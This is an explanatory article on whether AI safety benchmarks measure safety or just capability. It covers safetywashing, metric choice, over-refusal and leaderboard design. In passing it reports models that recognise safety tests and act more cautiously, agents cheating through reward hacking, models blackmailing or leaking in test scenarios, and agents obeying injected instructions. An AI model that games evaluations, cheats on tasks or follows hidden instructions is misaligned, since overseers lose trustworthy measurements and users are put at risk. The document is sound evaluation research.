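Here b is the number of benchmarks, z₁ is the model's rescaled score on benchmark 1, and w₁ is that benchmark's weight. The squares of the weights add up to 1. Benchmarks that agree more with the rest get larger weights.

Take four imaginary models, two capability benchmarks and one safety benchmark:

| Model | Benchmark X | Benchmark Y | Capability score | Safety benchmark |
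|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 1.65 | 55 |
| B | 70 | 50 | 0.45 | 65 |
| C | 50 | 60 | −0.07 | 45 |
| D | 40 | 20 | −2.03 | 30 |

When two benchmarks agree, both weights are 0.71. Model A is 1.26 standard deviations above the mean on X and 1.07 above it on Y, so its capability score is 0.71 × (1.26 + 1.07), or 1.65. The last step is to compute the Spearman rank correlation between the capability score and the safety benchmark. Only A and B swap places between the two rankings, so the correlation is 0.8. This method requires that a higher safety score always mean a safer model, so for a test of attacks the researchers count the share of attacks that fail.

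Ren and colleagues used twelve capability benchmarks, including MMLU, MATH, GSM8K and WinoGrande. They analyzed 26 chat models and, separately, 27 base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The first component explained 70.8% of the variance among the chat models and 78.3% among the base models. The chat models' scores on this component ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen-1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

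The capability score depends on the choice of capability benchmarks, so the team also correlated each safety benchmark with the amount of computation used in training. They could find or estimate that amount for 21 of the 26 chat models. The two methods mostly gave similar results. TruthfulQA, for example, had a correlation of 0.81 with the capability score and 0.83 with training computation.

### Results for the models of 2024

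To decide what counts as a high correlation, Ren and colleagues looked at how well capability benchmarks agreed with one another. The average correlation among chat models was 0.675. They treated anything below 0.40 as low. The main results for chat models were:

| Type of safety benchmark | Correlation with capability score |
|---|---|
| Human preference | MT-Bench 0.79, LMArena 0.62 |
| Knowledge of ethical norms | ETHICS 0.82 |
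| Behavior in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI −0.50 |
| Resisting sycophancy (repeating the user's opinion) | −0.67 |
| Social bias | BBQ, ambiguous questions −0.37; CrowS-Pairs 0.29; Discrim-Eval 0.33 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA 0.81 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks people can't easily check) | GPQA 0.78, QuALITY 0.89 |
| Older adversarial text tests | ANLI 0.82, AdvGLUE 0.66, AdvGLUE++ 0.46 |
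| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat refusals) | Three attack methods, −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Lacking weapons-related knowledge (WMDP) | Biology −0.88, chemistry −0.81, cybersecurity −0.86 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. Ren and colleagues found that verbal arguments were a poor guide to which ones would. People make similar arguments for all research on resisting hostile input, but ANLI tracked capability and the jailbreak tests did not. AdvGLUE adds typos and misleading rewording to older language tasks. The original tasks had almost the same correlation with capability (0.62), so the attacks did little to separate the benchmark from capability.

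The metric can matter as much as the questions. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. One measure of calibration, root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy on MMLU, while another, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96. The Brier score is a sum of two terms:

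Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

Here c is the model's confidence and p is the share of answers at that confidence that are right. The term (p − c)² measures calibration, but p(1 − p) shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. A model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. But the first has a Brier score of 0.09 and the second has 0.24, where lower is better, because the first answers more questions correctly.

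These figures describe openly available models from 2024 and earlier, such as Llama 2 and Qwen-1.5. Several of the capability benchmarks have since become saturated, but newer results still show one dominant component. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applies factor analysis, a related method, to the scores of 156 models on ten newer benchmarks, and a single factor accounts for 75% of the variance.

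Later audits also found that some safety benchmarks correlate with capability. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, which covers 53 models, benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another, and BBQ's accuracy score was more closely related to reasoning than to bias. For privacy and unsafe behavior, the correlation with capability was strongly negative. The audit's findings held for models released before and after October 2024. Measures of what agents do under pressure can be much less correlated with capability. In *PropensityBench*, the correlation between safety and LMArena ratings was only about 0.10.

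### Safetywashing and the proposed remedy

Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability improvements as safety progress. It can be deliberate public relations, but they also blame grant applications and the habit of treating anything from a safety team as safety research. One of their examples is BBQ, a benchmark that tests for bias with ambiguous questions and includes unambiguous ones for comparison. Google DeepMind reported results on the unambiguous questions as a safety metric for its Gemma models. Scores on those questions had a correlation of 0.77 with capability, so a developer could expect a larger model to score higher even if nobody had worked on bias.

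"Safetywashing" recommends that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, and that researchers design benchmarks with low correlations. It adds that a low correlation alone does not make a benchmark good. The paper also argues that norms for careful use are not enough. A common norm is to compare safety methods on the same model, which keeps capability roughly constant. But once a benchmark becomes popular, developers have a strong incentive to raise their scores by building a stronger model.

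adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a blog post about the work, connect the proposal to an observation by the computer scientist Rich Sutton that methods able to exploit growing computing power tend to overtake the rest. If a safety problem shrinks as models improve, they argue, researchers should spend their time on problems that won't. They limit the argument to benchmarks on which researchers try to raise scores. It doesn't cover diagnostic benchmarks, which show whether a model has reached a certain level of capability.

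### Objections and replies

A commenter on the blog post, shash42, objected that the correlations may reflect the history of AI more than the benchmarks themselves. Newer models are usually more capable, and their developers have usually done more safety work on them, so capability and safety scores could rise together even if a benchmark measured safety perfectly. If developers started removing weapons-related knowledge from their strongest models, the correlation for WMDP could change from negative to positive with the same questions. Someone could also lower a correlation by choosing which models to include.

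adamk, one of the post's authors, agreed that the correlations depend on the models and show no causal link. He defended them as a practical starting point for predicting which safety problems will persist, and thought the method made most sense for models trained with similar techniques. The results for base models give a partial answer to the objection, because these models have not had the later training in which developers do much of their safety work. TruthfulQA still had a correlation of 0.70 with capability among them. Safety work on newer chat models therefore can't explain the whole pattern, at least for that benchmark.

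The objection looks stronger for refusals. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten AI agents trained models on a task that did not mention safety. On StrongREJECT, where a higher score means that the model's answers to harmful requests were more useful, the base model scored 16.9. Three of the trained models did worse, scoring between 31.4 and 43.6, and the other seven did better, scoring 12.2 or lower. Training choices can evidently change this kind of safety a lot in either direction, so its correlation with capability in any sample will depend partly on who trained the models.

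Another objection is that a property can improve with capability and still be a safety property. A hospital that wants a model to invent fewer drug doses does not care whether the improvement came from safety research or from a larger model. Ren and colleagues don't really dispute this, but they argue that such a property will probably improve anyway and so needs less research. They also count it as a success when a new technique makes safety rise with scale, so a good benchmark could start failing their test because developers had solved the problem in every strong model.

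They also warn that better scores on properties such as truthfulness do not mean lower overall risk, because the capability gains that raise those scores also make misuse more dangerous. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* gives the example of GPT-5, which is more knowledgeable than GPT-2 but may count as less safe because it could help with weapon design in ways GPT-2 couldn't.

The test can show that a column adds little to a ranking, or that a higher score is weak evidence of safety work, but not that the property it measures is unimportant. For the hospital, the rate of invented doses matters even if it ranks models in the same order as MMLU.

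Correlation also doesn't show how much models' scores differ. Another commenter, nostalgebraist, pointed out that if all models score about the same on a benchmark, nobody will advertise a tiny gain on it, even if scores on it correlate strongly with capability. The spread of scores should therefore be reported with the correlation.

### The 2026 audit of agent-safety benchmarks

In July 2026, five independent researchers carried out a related test on benchmarks for AI agents (Wang, Han and colleagues, *Safety, or Just Capability?*). They ran four safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025, and measured the models' capability with MMLU and GPQA Diamond.

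The clearest results concern R-Judge, in which a model reads 571 records of agents at work and labels each one safe or unsafe. The correct label is "unsafe" for 52.7% of them. Depending on the metric, R-Judge either tracked capability or hardly did so at all:

| Metric | Definition | Correlation with MMLU (20 models) | Correlation with GPQA (20 models) | Score for always answering "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
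| Specificity | Share of safe records labeled safe | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Recall | Share of unsafe records labeled unsafe | 0.40 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of specificity and recall | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of recall and precision | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

R-Judge's official metric is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe records labeled "unsafe"). A program that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 of 2π/(1 + π), where π is the share of unsafe records. In R-Judge, π is 0.527, so the program scores 0.69. That is higher than five of the 21 models with usable results, even though those five could tell safe and unsafe records apart to some degree.

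Specificity would pass Ren and colleagues' test, but it is a poor metric on its own because a program that always answered "safe" would get a perfect score. Balanced accuracy gives 0.50 to that program and to one that always answers "unsafe", yet it would fail the test. It would probably fail because specificity and recall each depend heavily on how readily a model answers "unsafe". Averaging them cancels much of that tendency and leaves the model's skill at telling the records apart, which is closer to what MMLU and GPQA measure. Choosing a metric for its low correlation with capability could therefore make a benchmark worse.

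Low capability can also raise a safety score. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, and it counts a failed attempt as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest models in the audit, had the best AgentHarm safety score of the 18 models that completed the three main benchmarks. It may have scored well partly because it attempted harmful tasks and failed.

To see whether two safety benchmarks agree for reasons other than capability, researchers can calculate a partial correlation, which removes the part that capability explains. The usual formula is

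ρ(x, y | c) = (ρ_xy − ρ_xc ρ_yc) / √((1 − ρ_xc²)(1 − ρ_yc²))

where x and y are the safety benchmarks and c is the capability score. If x and y have a correlation of 0.70 with each other and 0.80 with capability, the partial correlation is (0.70 − 0.64) / 0.36, or about 0.17. Most of the apparent agreement was capability.

Wang and colleagues used a slight variant of this formula and found a partial correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test across 19 models. The 95% interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97 when they allowed for differences between developers. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation is evidence that they measure the same thing, but not that either measures safety in general.

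The audit also supports shash42's point about the choice of models. One test put models in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information. The correlation between avoiding these actions and capability was −0.44 among the original 21 models and −0.16 in a larger group of 40. It was 0.59 among eight OpenAI models and −0.90 among five Qwen models. The OpenAI and Qwen figures come from very few models, but they show how much a pooled correlation could depend on which developers are in the sample.

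### What nine or twenty models can establish

The correlation between R-Judge specificity and MMLU was 0.85 for the first nine models that Wang and colleagues tested, but only 0.16 with twenty models. Someone who had stopped at nine would have concluded that specificity measured almost the same thing as MMLU.

An approximate 95% interval shows how uncertain each figure was. The standard method, due to the statistician Ronald Fisher, converts the correlation r to

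z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

then adds and subtracts 1.96/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models, and converts both ends back. For r = 0.85 and n = 9, z is 1.26 and the margin is 0.80. The interval for z is 0.46 to 2.06, which corresponds to correlations of 0.43 to 0.97. For r = 0.16 and n = 20, the same steps give −0.30 to 0.56.

Taken at face value, the nine models were enough to rule out a correlation of zero, but not to distinguish a moderate correlation from a nearly perfect one. The interval for the twenty models includes both zero and 0.50, so it doesn't show whether the correlation is above the 0.40 threshold. The two intervals also overlap. Fisher's method assumes that the models are independent and drawn at random, and it is only approximate for rank correlations, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

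Other small samples have been just as misleading. R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety seemed to conflict in the first seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from those 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.50 in either direction. *RSI Arena* compares benchmarks with human ratings of ten models, and treats any correlation between −0.65 and 0.65 as possibly due to chance.

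The 2024 results need the same caution, though the high correlations are more secure than the low ones. With 26 chat models, the whole interval lies above 0.40 only if the measured correlation is at least 0.68. ETHICS meets this threshold, with an interval of 0.64 to 0.92. Discrim-Eval's correlation of 0.33 counted as low, but its interval runs from −0.06 to 0.64, so it could belong in either group. Eight of the models were different sizes of Qwen-1.5, so the sample contained less independent evidence than 26 unrelated models would provide.

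### A procedure for leaderboard makers

A leaderboard's makers can test a candidate safety benchmark as follows:

1. Choose the metric before looking at any correlations, and make higher scores mean safer. Calculate the score of a program that always refuses or always gives the same label. If it beats real models, fix the metric first.
2. Test at least 25 models from several developers, and preferably about 60. Even if the measured correlation is exactly zero, it takes 25 models to get an interval that stays between −0.40 and 0.40. If it is 0.16, it takes 59, and if it is 0.30, about 300.
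3. Calculate the capability score from benchmarks that play no part in the safety score. Repeat the analysis with a plain average of the rescaled scores. adamk expected this to give very similar results, so a large difference would be a warning.
4. Calculate the rank correlation and its interval. To allow for similarities within a developer's models, draw whole developers at random, with repeats, several thousand times, and take the middle 95% of the resulting correlations. Then leave out each developer in turn, and analyze older and newer models separately.
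5. Ignore the sign and compare the interval with 0.40. The benchmark fails if the whole interval is above 0.40 and passes if it is all below. Otherwise the result is undecided, and the makers need more models.
6. If the benchmark passes, check that it agrees with another test of the same property after removing capability. Without this check, a very noisy benchmark would pass.

Ignoring the sign of the correlation differs from the approach of Ren and colleagues, who count strongly negative correlations as no risk for safetywashing. Their choice makes sense for detecting safetywashing, since a developer can't raise such a score by building a stronger model. In a ranking, though, a benchmark with a correlation of −0.88 adds as little information as one with a correlation of 0.88, because it puts the models in roughly the reverse of their capability order.

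*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* publishes its scores for all 53 models, so the makers of a new benchmark only have to run it on some of the same models to apply the procedure. They can also use the paper's relabeling test, which checks whether a benchmark correlates more strongly with others of its own kind or with capability benchmarks. OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, clearly correlated more strongly with its own kind.

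A benchmark that fails this test should not count as separate evidence of safety in the ranking, and a higher score on it should not support a claim that a developer has made a model safer. The leaderboard's makers can look for a version that isolates the property better, such as calibration error instead of the Brier score. If none exists and the property matters to users, they can still publish the results as a requirement, such as a maximum rate of invented drug doses. A test of dangerous knowledge such as WMDP belongs in a separate column for dangerous capability, where a strong relation with general capability is part of what readers need to be warned about.

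## Choosing a set of safety benchmarks

A safety benchmark can add information to the capability ranking and still cover only one kind of safety. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several leading models were rated "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate under ordinary use, but every model did worse when testers added jailbreaks. Stanford HAI also cites studies in which training meant to improve one property, such as safety, fairness or privacy, consistently made others worse. A leaderboard with a single safety benchmark could show the improvement without showing which other properties got worse.

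Leaderboard makers therefore need several safety benchmarks that measure different things. Picking one for refusal, one for bias, one for privacy and so on works only if benchmarks with the same label are more or less interchangeable.

### Benchmarks that share a label

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* evaluates 53 models from 31 families on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. It labels each benchmark by what its creators said it measured. The capability labels are reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization. The safety labels are refusal, over-refusal, safety detection, bias, ethics, privacy and unsafe behavior. After dropping four saturated benchmarks and four with formatting problems, the paper calculates the rank correlation between every pair of the remaining 48.

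Capability benchmarks with the same label mostly ranked the models similarly, but safety benchmarks often did not. For the refusal, safety detection and bias labels, correlations between benchmarks with the same label varied widely, and many were close to zero or negative, so two bias benchmarks could rank the same models in unrelated orders.

The team also fitted a simple form of item response theory to the individual answers. They did this twice for each pair of benchmarks, once with a single ability per model for both benchmarks and once with a separate ability for each. They hid a fifth of the answers and measured how well each version predicted them using AUC, the chance that the fit gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Using separate abilities raised AUC only slightly, by 0.012 for capability benchmarks with the same label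 and by 0.032, nearly three times as much, for safety benchmarks with the same label.

Capability labels had the opposite problem, in that most of them made little difference. Knowledge and reasoning benchmarks often correlated as strongly with each other as with benchmarks of their own kind. Using separate abilities improved AUC by 0.011 for a knowledge benchmark paired with a reasoning benchmark, and by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. Summarization was the only exception. Separate leaderboard columns for knowledge and reasoning may therefore show nearly the same ranking. If a leaderboard includes only one refusal benchmark, however, another refusal benchmark might contradict its ranking.

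Weak agreement doesn't prove that the safety benchmarks are badly made. The paper gives the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns by adding up five signs that need not be correlated. "Bias" may likewise cover several separate problems. If so, no single bias benchmark can represent the others, and the leaderboard should label its benchmark with the problem it tests.

### Scoring format and the BBQ case

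Some of the agreement between benchmarks comes from how they score answers. The researchers tried to predict the correlation between each pair of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks from whether the two shared a label and whether they shared a scoring format. The formats were multiple choice, free answers that must match a stored answer, and free answers that a language model grades.

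Sharing a format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a label (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When the team reduced format to two categories, graded by a language model or not, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the effect of the label disappeared. For example, SGBench's multiple-choice refusal test ranked models more like other multiple-choice benchmarks than like refusal tests with free answers.

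One benchmark's ranking of models by gender bias was closer to its own ranking by racial bias than to another benchmark's ranking by gender bias. So if two refusal benchmarks agree and both use a language model as grader, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Leaderboard makers who want to confirm a result should use a second benchmark with a different format.

BBQ's questions help explain why its accuracy score tracks reasoning more closely than bias. In a typical item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A model that picks John may be biased, or it may just be reasoning badly. BBQ's average absolute correlation with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than with other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23).

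DecodingTrust-Fair had a similar result with knowledge (0.14). It gives a model a person's race, gender, age and education, asks it to predict whether they earn more than $50,000 a year, and penalizes predictions that differ between groups. A model that knows more about actual inequality may score worse. The BBQ result matters more in practice because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

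### Agent benchmarks that disagree

Safety benchmarks for AI agents differ even more in what they measure. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) catalogued 40 of them and ran twelve models on four benchmarks. These covered three risks: carrying out harmful tasks for a user, obeying malicious instructions hidden in a web page or document (indirect prompt injection), and breaking ethical or safety limits to reach a goal.

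They measured the agreement with Kendall's W, which extends rank correlation to more than two rankings. It runs from 0, when the rankings cancel out completely, to 1, when they are identical:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of rankings and n is the number of models. S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's rank total and the average total. For example, if three benchmarks rank models A, B, C and D as (1, 2, 3, 4), (2, 1, 3, 4) and (1, 2, 4, 3), the totals are 4, 5, 10 and 11. Their average is 7.5, so S is 37. The largest possible S is 45, so W = 37/45, or about 0.82.

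Li and colleagues found a W of 0.10, with a p-value of 0.94, meaning that unrelated rankings would agree at least this much 94% of the time. The W is below 0.25, the average for four unrelated rankings, and corresponds to an average correlation of about −0.2 between pairs of benchmarks, from (4W − 1)/3. Twelve models are too few to show that the benchmarks conflict, but the results give no sign that a good result on one predicts a good result on the others.

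Safety benchmarks for agents can give different results because they measure different behaviors. For example, a model that refuses to write malware for a user might still obey a command hidden in an email. When two tests measure the same behavior, their results can agree well, as Wang and colleagues found for AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test. A suite for agents therefore needs at least one benchmark for each risk its makers care about.

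### Three factors in eight benchmarks

A larger study gives a better idea of how many different things safety benchmarks measure. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 192 models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 items in total. They applied the two-parameter formula to each benchmark, counting the answer the benchmark rewards as correct, so each model got up to eight ability estimates. For the 134 models with complete results, they then used factor analysis to look for a few underlying scores that could explain the correlations among the eight estimates.

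A single factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. The team named the three factors after the benchmarks most closely tied to them:

| Factor | Benchmark | What it tests | How it grades answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model |
| Refusal strictness | SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model |
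| Refusal strictness | AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Language model |
| Refusal strictness (reversed) | OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Language model |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Answering truthfully | Text similarity |
| Truthfulness | Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Text matching |
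| Contextual harm | Health-ORSC | Handling health requests where harm depends on context | Text matching |

Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01. Models that did better on AHB tended to do worse on TruthfulQA, with a correlation of −0.56. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench had a correlation of 0.89, so a suite that includes both mostly counts the same behavior twice.

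Five of the eight benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, yet they are spread over all three factors, perhaps partly because their grading methods differ. A language model grades every benchmark in the refusal group, both contextual harm benchmarks use text matching, and the two truthfulness benchmarks use other automatic methods. Scoring format strongly affected correlations in the 56-benchmark study, so some apparent differences between kinds of safety could come from the grading methods.

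The number of factors is also uncertain. One standard criterion favored two when the team analyzed individual items, but they consider it firmly established only that there are at least two. They describe the factor names as summaries of the pattern, not validated properties. Even so, a single overall safety ability fits these results poorly.

### When refusal and over-refusal cancel out

OR-Bench-Hard loads on the same factor as HarmBench, but with the opposite sign. Its correlations with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench were between −0.77 and −0.67. A higher OR-Bench-Hard score means that a model answers more harmless requests that look harmful, and models that are strict about harmful requests tend to refuse these too.

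If a leaderboard averages these three benchmarks, much of the difference between models disappears. Suppose the makers first rescale each benchmark to have a variance of 1. The variance of the sum is then 3 plus twice the sum of the three correlations:

3 + 2(0.89 − 0.77 − 0.67) = 1.90

Now reverse OR-Bench-Hard, so that a higher score means refusing more harmless requests. Its two correlations become positive:

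3 + 2(0.89 + 0.77 + 0.67) = 7.66

The variance is four times as large, so the models' totals are spread twice as widely. The random error in each benchmark hasn't changed, so it is less likely to alter the ranking.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues saw the effect when they tried to reproduce full rankings from only 25 items. They measured the rank correlation between the predicted and full rankings for models they had not used to choose the items. For the three refusal benchmarks, with items chosen to suit each model, the correlation was 0.79 with the original scores and 0.96 after reversal. For all eight benchmarks, with items chosen at random, reversal raised it from 0.65 to 0.82. Reversing one benchmark's scores improved the eight-benchmark average more than any of their more sophisticated methods of choosing items.

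However, the ranking they were trying to reproduce also changed. Three imaginary models show what happens (all scores are percentages):

| Model | Refusal test 1 | Refusal test 2 | Harmless requests answered | Average | Average after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90 | 90 | 30 | 70 | 83.3 |
| Balanced | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| Permissive | 60 | 60 | 90 | 70 | 43.3 |

After reversal, the average is a sensible measure of strictness, since it ranks the strict model first and the permissive one last, with clear gaps between them. But it makes no sense as a measure of good behavior, because the strict model gets credit for refusing 70% of harmless requests. Its score would go up if it started refusing the emergency doctor's question about an overdose.

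The original average puts the balanced model first, which most users would probably prefer, but it ties the strict and permissive models at 70 even though they behave very differently. It also counts refusal twice because two tests measure it, so a program that refused everything would score 66.7 and one that answered everything would score 33.3. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn about both the double counting and the hidden trade-off, and recommend reporting abilities separately when the benchmarks distinguish them.

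The high recovery figure shows that strictness is easy to measure with few items, so it does not justify publishing the reversed score as "safety". A leaderboard meant to reward good behavior should leave the over-refusal score unreversed, even though a stable result may require more items. The 56-benchmark study supports scoring refusal and over-refusal separately, because modeling them as separate abilities raised AUC by 0.062, more than for any other pair of labels.

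Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index that tests models on harmful and harmless requests about the same types of harm. The index combines the share of harmful requests refused with the share of harmless requests answered. The first share gets more weight because the index only covers harms that almost everyone condemns. Artificial Analysis left out bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgment, and data privacy, which depends heavily on context.

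### What the HarmBench score mixes together

A single refusal benchmark can combine several behaviors, and some refusal benchmarks no longer separate models well. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) introduced a suite of five benchmarks because developers' safety tests were largely unstandardized. Four of the five could measure how readily models refuse harmful requests. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined the results of 81 models and found that three of these four were saturated, with average pass rates of 92% to 94%. Only HarmBench, at 67%, still separated the models well enough to analyze.

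About half of HarmBench's items are direct requests for something harmful, a quarter place such a request in a longer scenario, and a quarter are requests to reproduce copyrighted text. If one tendency to refuse explained all the answers, an IRT fit with a single ability should predict them about as well as a fit with three.

Stewart and colleagues hid 20% of the answers and compared the fits' predictions of them using log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the fit gave to what the model actually did. The best single-ability fit had a log-loss of 0.322, and the three-ability fit, with one ability per item type, had 0.258. This means the typical probability given to the real outcome rose from about 72% to 77%. The three-ability fit predicted better in all five random splits of the data.

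Copyright items differed most from the others. The abilities for direct requests and longer scenarios correlated at 0.79 with each other, but at only 0.45 and 0.60 with the ability for copyright items. Stewart and colleagues think this is because reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorized it in training, not on whether it recognizes a harmful request. Without the copyright items, two abilities still predicted better than one, but only slightly (0.278 against 0.293).

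Mixing the item types can also distort comparisons between developers. On 13 items, OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall refusal ability had clearly different pass rates. Among models with the same ability for the relevant item type, only one item showed such a difference. The combined score may therefore have created most of the differences, although the separate abilities could also have absorbed real differences between the developers.

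The results depend on HELM's version of HarmBench, which uses two language models as graders, and on Stewart and colleagues' decision to count only a perfect score as a pass. HarmBench's original grader might produce different results. Still, a leaderboard that uses HarmBench could easily publish the three item types separately and leave copyright out of its refusal score.

### What existing safety benchmarks rarely test

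Leaderboard makers have a narrower choice of safety benchmarks than the number available suggests. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only known risks, using prompts or triggers that their creators fixed in advance. Only two looked for unanticipated risks. In 68%, the tests were isolated single-turn exchanges, in which the model gives one answer to one message. Such tests miss cases where a user gradually talks a model into something over a long conversation, and they provide little evidence about how an agent behaves over dozens of steps.

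Only 38% of the benchmarks had definitions or measures based on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. In the others, "harmful" may mean only what a few researchers considered harmful, which could help explain why benchmarks with the same label disagree. The reviewers describe their counts as rough trends because they classified the benchmarks by hand.

The review also found that 79% of benchmarks rely mainly on pass rates. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish between more and less severe harms, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. If a benchmark ignores severity, a response that insults someone counts as much as one that helps someone build a weapon.

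Pass rates also don't reflect how often a situation comes up. To correct for this, the reviewers multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 95.1% of requests for hateful or toxic content. The second type was nearly three times as common, so the estimated rates were about 1 and 7 failures per 100,000 queries. This method is useful for choosing which everyday harms to test, but it would be a bad way to decide whether to test for weapons risks, where a single failure could matter more than thousands of insults.

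### Models that recognize a test

A safety score is also less informative if the model can tell that it is being tested, because it may behave more carefully than in ordinary use and get too good a score. According to a December 2026 headline on the *AI safety* page of the news site AIAIAI.FYI, OpenAI says that newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers.

Statistical checks can help detect models that answer more cautiously when they are being evaluated. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible, sometimes only on certain items. They then looked for unusual patterns of answers and for sudden changes from a model's earlier results. Together, the two checks caught 94% to 97% of these runs. But the models were only following a written instruction, and the team didn't test any that had learned to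 hide the change. The check for unusual patterns was also set to wrongly flag a tenth of normal models.

It is therefore safer for a leaderboard to include some tests that look like ordinary work and to use more than one style of test. A bad result is still informative, because a model that misbehaves when it may have detected the test is unlikely to behave better when it hasn't.

### The Center for AI Safety's Risk Index

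The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, had to make these choices for the Risk Index on its AI Dashboard. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes the six tests in the index at its launch in late 2025. The index averages them on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. The selection may have changed since then, but the original six make a good example:

| Test | What raises the risk score | Main subject |
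|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, refusal set | Useful answers to biology questions that could serve good or bad purposes | Misuse |
| Agent Red Teaming | Giving in to jailbreaks | Misuse |
| Humanity's Last Exam, miscalibration | Too much confidence on difficult academic questions | Reliability |
| MASK | Giving deliberately false answers under pressure | Honesty |
| Machiavelli | Scheming, exploiting or deceiving in text-based scenarios | Deception and harmful behavior |
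| TextQuests Harm | Intentionally harmful actions in text adventure games | Harmful behavior |

The selection has three strengths. It covers both deliberate misuse and things a model might do on its own, it doesn't rely on refusal tests alone, and its scores differed between leading models. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score at launch, 33.6, while Gemini 3 Pro came ninth even though it led the Center's capability rankings. One reason for caution is that Anthropic had noted in its own audit that Claude Opus 4.5 tended to recognize evaluations.

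Some of the tests probably overlap. Machiavelli and TextQuests Harm both put the model in a fictional text world, and together they make up a third of the average. MASK and Machiavelli both involve deception. But a model might lie when a user pressures it and still play a game honestly, so the Center would need to check the rank correlations between the tests before dropping any.

The miscalibration test has a different problem, which is that its score depends partly on capability. If a model always gives its confidence as 90% but gets only 10% of the questions right, its calibration error is 80 points. If a stronger version gets 60% right with the same stated confidence, the error falls to 30 points. Its risk score improves by 50 points on this test, and by more than 8 on the six-test average, even though its stated confidence hasn't changed. A leaderboard could show accuracy next to the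 calibration error so readers can see where an improvement came from.

Like AgentHarm, the virology test can reward low capability, because a model that doesn't know the answers looks as safe as one that refuses to give them. This problem probably matters less for the strongest models.

The most important omission is a test for over-refusal. A model that refused everything would do very well on the virology and jailbreak tests, and nothing in the index would penalize it for refusing harmless requests. Artificial Analysis's Safety Index avoids this problem but doesn't test whether a model lies under pressure or harms others in pursuit of a goal. The two indices overlap mainly in misuse and jailbreaks, so a model could do well on one and badly on the other without either index being wrong.

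A suite could also cover chemical weapons, data protection, bias and harmful manipulation. These are among the nine risk areas in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, but none has its own test among the Center's six. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, runs 17 private benchmarks across the nine areas and reports them separately. Leaving out bias may be reasonable for an index of high-risk behavior. The lack of a chemical weapons test is harder to justify if the index has one for biology, although the two tests may rank models similarly. GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon rank in the same order on chemical and biological misuse in Gray Swan's results, but three models are far too few to show whether the rankings generally match.

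A benchmark for reward hacking, which here means cheating to complete an ordinary task, would be a useful addition for anyone who uses agents. Gray Swan measures reward hacking in 25 scenarios. Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8%, so the benchmark still separates current models.

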